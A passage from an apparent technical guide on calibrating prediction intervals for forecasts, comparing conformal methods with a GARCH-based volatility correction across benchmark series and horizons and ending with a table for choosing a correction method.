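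The bound is loose for most practical records. With a starting rate of 0.2 and a step of 0.005, it is 0.805/5 = 0.161 after 1,000 periods, or about 83 years of monthly sales. Average coverage could therefore be anywhere from about 64% to 96%. Guaranteeing average coverage within one percentage point of the target takes 16,100 periods. Actual coverage is usually much closer to the target than the bound guarantees.

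A larger step tightens the bound but makes the intervals erratic. With a step of 0.05, the bound after 1,000 periods is 0.017, but five misses in a row lower the working rate from 0.2 to 0 and make the next interval infinite. In a later paper, *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès tune the step size over time.

The method does not guarantee coverage on any particular date. *Unifying Different Theories of Conformal Prediction* (2025) calls the guarantee weaker than the usual one because it applies only to average coverage over the stream of data. The useless forecaster described earlier, who issues only infinite and empty intervals, also achieves that average coverage.

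### Later methods

Later methods differ mainly in what they adjust:

- Quantile tracking adjusts the half-width directly. With a step of 1.6 units, a miss adds about 1.3 units to each side and a hit removes 0.3.
- EnbPI (ensemble batch prediction intervals) trains several models on resampled data. It measures each past error using only the models that did not train on that observation, and takes quantiles of those errors.
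- SPCI (sequential predictive conformal inference) trains a random forest to predict the quantiles of the next error from the latest errors, so it can learn that large errors follow large ones.
- Volatility correction, which Cho and Matteson (2026), in *Volatility-Corrected Prediction Intervals*, proposed in October 2026, keeps the spread that the model states and multiplies it by a forecast of how far the errors will exceed or fall short of it.

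The last of these uses a GARCH model, a standard tool in finance for volatility that comes in spells. Let $e_t$ be the forecast error divided by the model's stated standard deviation, and let $s_t$ be the correction factor. Then

$$s_{t+1}^2=\omega+a\,e_t^2+b\,s_t^2,$$

where ω, a and b are estimated from past errors. The method also estimates the shape of the remaining errors, which need not be normal.

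Suppose the stated standard deviation is 40 units, the current factor is 1, and the estimates are ω = 0.1, a = 0.2 and b = 0.7. Sales then miss the forecast by 120 units, so $e_t$ is 3. The new factor is √2.6, or 1.61, and an 80% interval with normal errors widens from 51 to 83 units on either side. Adaptive conformal inference would add about half a unit and quantile tracking 1.3, and each would add just as much if the outcome had missed the interval by only one unit. If the large error was a one-off, the fast reaction leaves later intervals too wide, because the extra variance here takes between six and seven months to halve.

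Cho and Matteson compared the methods on four daily series: bike rentals, river flow, electricity demand and nitrogen dioxide. The forecasts came from Chronos-Bolt, Moirai 2.0 and TimesFM 2.5. Their main measure is the typical distance, in percentage points, between the stated 80% and the coverage over the latest 100 forecasts. Even correct intervals would score about 4 points if their hits were independent. The table averages the results over the four series and three models:

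| Method | Overall coverage, 1–4 days ahead | Local error, 1–4 days | Local error, 9–16 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 78% | 8.7 | 12.0 |
| Adaptive conformal inference | 80% | 15.3 | 17.1 |
| Quantile tracking | 79% | 12.6 | 14.0 |
| EnbPI | 77% | 16.8 | 20.1 |
| SPCI | 76% | 14.6 | 19.0 |
| Volatility correction | 80% | 5.7 | 9.1 |

Volatility correction had the lowest local error in 34 of 36 combinations of series, model and range of horizons. The uncorrected intervals beat all four conformal methods in 35 of the 36. Adaptive conformal inference raised overall coverage from 78% to 80% but made coverage much less even over time.

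Volatility correction probably did better because the conformal methods measured errors around the point forecast and so discarded the model's own quantiles, which already widened in difficult periods. If so, much of its advantage comes from keeping those widths and not from GARCH. Comparing it with a conformal method that starts from the model's quantiles, such as Romano and colleagues' method, would separate the two effects.

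The step size matters too. Doubling the step for quantile tracking cut its average local error at one to four days from 12.6 to 9.9 points. On nitrogen dioxide, it then beat volatility correction in eight of nine comparisons. Cho and Matteson conclude that neither adaptive conformal inference nor quantile tracking consistently approaches their method, even with the best step they tried. But the doubled step was the largest they tried, so a larger one might do better.

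They also rank SPCI as the best conformal method by local error, although quantile tracking had the lower error in 32 of the 36 combinations. They report median widths, which reveal little about how wide the intervals become in volatile periods. Average interval scores would have shown whether the steadier coverage was worth the extra width in those periods.

### Forecasts several steps ahead

Each horizon needs its own record of errors and its own correction. Feedback is also slower at long horizons. A firm that forecasts monthly issues eleven more twelve-month forecasts before it learns whether January's interval contained the actual value.

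Wang and Girolimetto describe which guarantees still hold under this delay. Split conformal prediction keeps its guarantee at each horizon if the errors at that horizon are exchangeable, which is unlikely because the forecasts overlap. No one has established a long-run guarantee for adaptive conformal inference beyond one step ahead. There is one for conformal PID control, which extends quantile tracking by also reacting to the accumulated excess of misses and can include a forecast of the next error. This guarantee requires bounded errors and a strong enough reaction when misses accumulate, and its bound after a given number of periods gets looser as the horizon grows.

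Another extension, AcMCP (autocorrelated multistep conformal prediction), uses the correlation between overlapping errors to help predict the next error. This can make the intervals more efficient, but its long-run guarantee is the same kind as PID control's. None of these guarantees covers all twelve months at once.

A short record limits any correction at long horizons. The earlier firm has 24 one-month errors, so the conformal rule takes the 20th smallest for an 80% interval and the largest for a 95% interval. But the firm's 13 twelve-month errors overlap so much that they provide little more information than one or two independent errors would. A correction based on them would mostly reflect what happened in a single year.

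### A 95% interval from deciles

Many pre-trained models output nothing beyond the 0.1 and 0.9 quantiles, so a 95% interval has to come partly from somewhere else. Cho and Matteson first reduce the deciles to a single standard deviation. If m is the point forecast, $q_k$ a decile and $z_k$ the standard normal value at the same level, the best-fitting figure is

$$\hat\sigma=\frac{\sum_k z_k\,(q_k-m)}{\sum_k z_k^2}.$$

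For the running example's normal deciles, this gives 40 units, and multiplying by 1.96 gives the usual 422 to 578.

The multiplier is the weak point, because deciles contain little information about the tails. The earlier Student t distribution with three degrees of freedom has an 80% interval of 449 to 551. Its deciles give a standard deviation of about 38, so the normal multiplier gives a 95% interval of 425 to 575. That interval contains only about 90% of outcomes, and the correct one is 400 to 600.

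Past errors can supply the multiplier instead:

1. For each held-out month, calculate $\hat\sigma$ from the deciles that the model issued at the time.
2. Divide the absolute forecast error by it.
3. With 99 such ratios, take the 95th smallest.
4. Multiply the next month's $\hat\sigma$ by that ratio to get the half-width.

In the Student t example, the ratio would be about 2.6, which gives an interval of 400 to 600. This method is split conformal prediction with scaled errors, so it has the same guarantee under the same condition. Only four of the 99 ratios lie beyond the chosen one, so the estimate is noisy. With 19 ratios, the minimum, the estimate depends entirely on the largest ratio.

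Relabelling is riskier for outer quantiles. *Evaluating Uncertainty Calibration in Probabilistic Time Series Foundation Models* fitted recalibration maps on deciles and applied them to the outer quantiles of four models that could produce them. At the 0.01 level, the pooled error was 7.7 points without correction and 10.3 with isotonic recalibration, which reuses the correction for the 0.1 quantile beyond the fitted range. Platt scaling, which extends a smooth two-parameter curve into the tails, reduced the error to 3.9 points. When the maps were also fitted on outer levels, isotonic recalibration did best, with an error of 1.9 points.

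Cho and Matteson's results at the 95% level are direct evidence on intervals built from decile forecasts. These are again averages over the four series and three models:

| Method | Coverage, 1–4 days | Coverage, 9–16 days | Local error, 1–4 days | Local error, 9–16 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adaptive conformal inference | 95% | 94% | 6.0 | 8.6 |
| Quantile tracking | 94% | 94% | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| Volatility correction | 93% | 92% | 3.9 | 6.7 |

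Volatility correction was again the steadiest, but its intervals were slightly too narrow. For river flow 9 to 16 days ahead, they covered only 88% to 89% of outcomes, so they missed more than twice as often as stated. Cho and Matteson say the method is weak at long horizons because GARCH forecasts return quickly to the average volatility and because a wrong error distribution has more effect in the tails.

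### Choosing a correction

The choice depends on how many past errors are available at the horizon in question and how stable they are. The thresholds below are rough:

| Past errors at that horizon | Behaviour of the errors | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| Fewer than 20 | Any | None based on these errors alone; use a formula or errors from similar products |
| 20 to 100 | Stable | Split conformal prediction, with scaled errors if the model's stated spread varies |
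| More than 100 | Stable | Conformalised quantiles, or relabelling at each horizon if the whole distribution matters |
| More than 100 | Size drifts slowly | Quantile tracking, with a step size chosen on past data |
| More than 250 | Calm and volatile spells | Volatility correction, mainly at short horizons |

Overlapping errors provide less information than the same number of independent errors, so 100 consecutive twelve-month errors belong in the top row. The firm with 60 months of sales could use split conformal prediction for next month but should calculate its twelve-month intervals with a formula.

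The firm should test any correction method on past data before using it, by fitting the correction on earlier outcomes and comparing the interval scores of the corrected and original intervals on later ones. If the corrected intervals don't score better, the firm should keep the originals.
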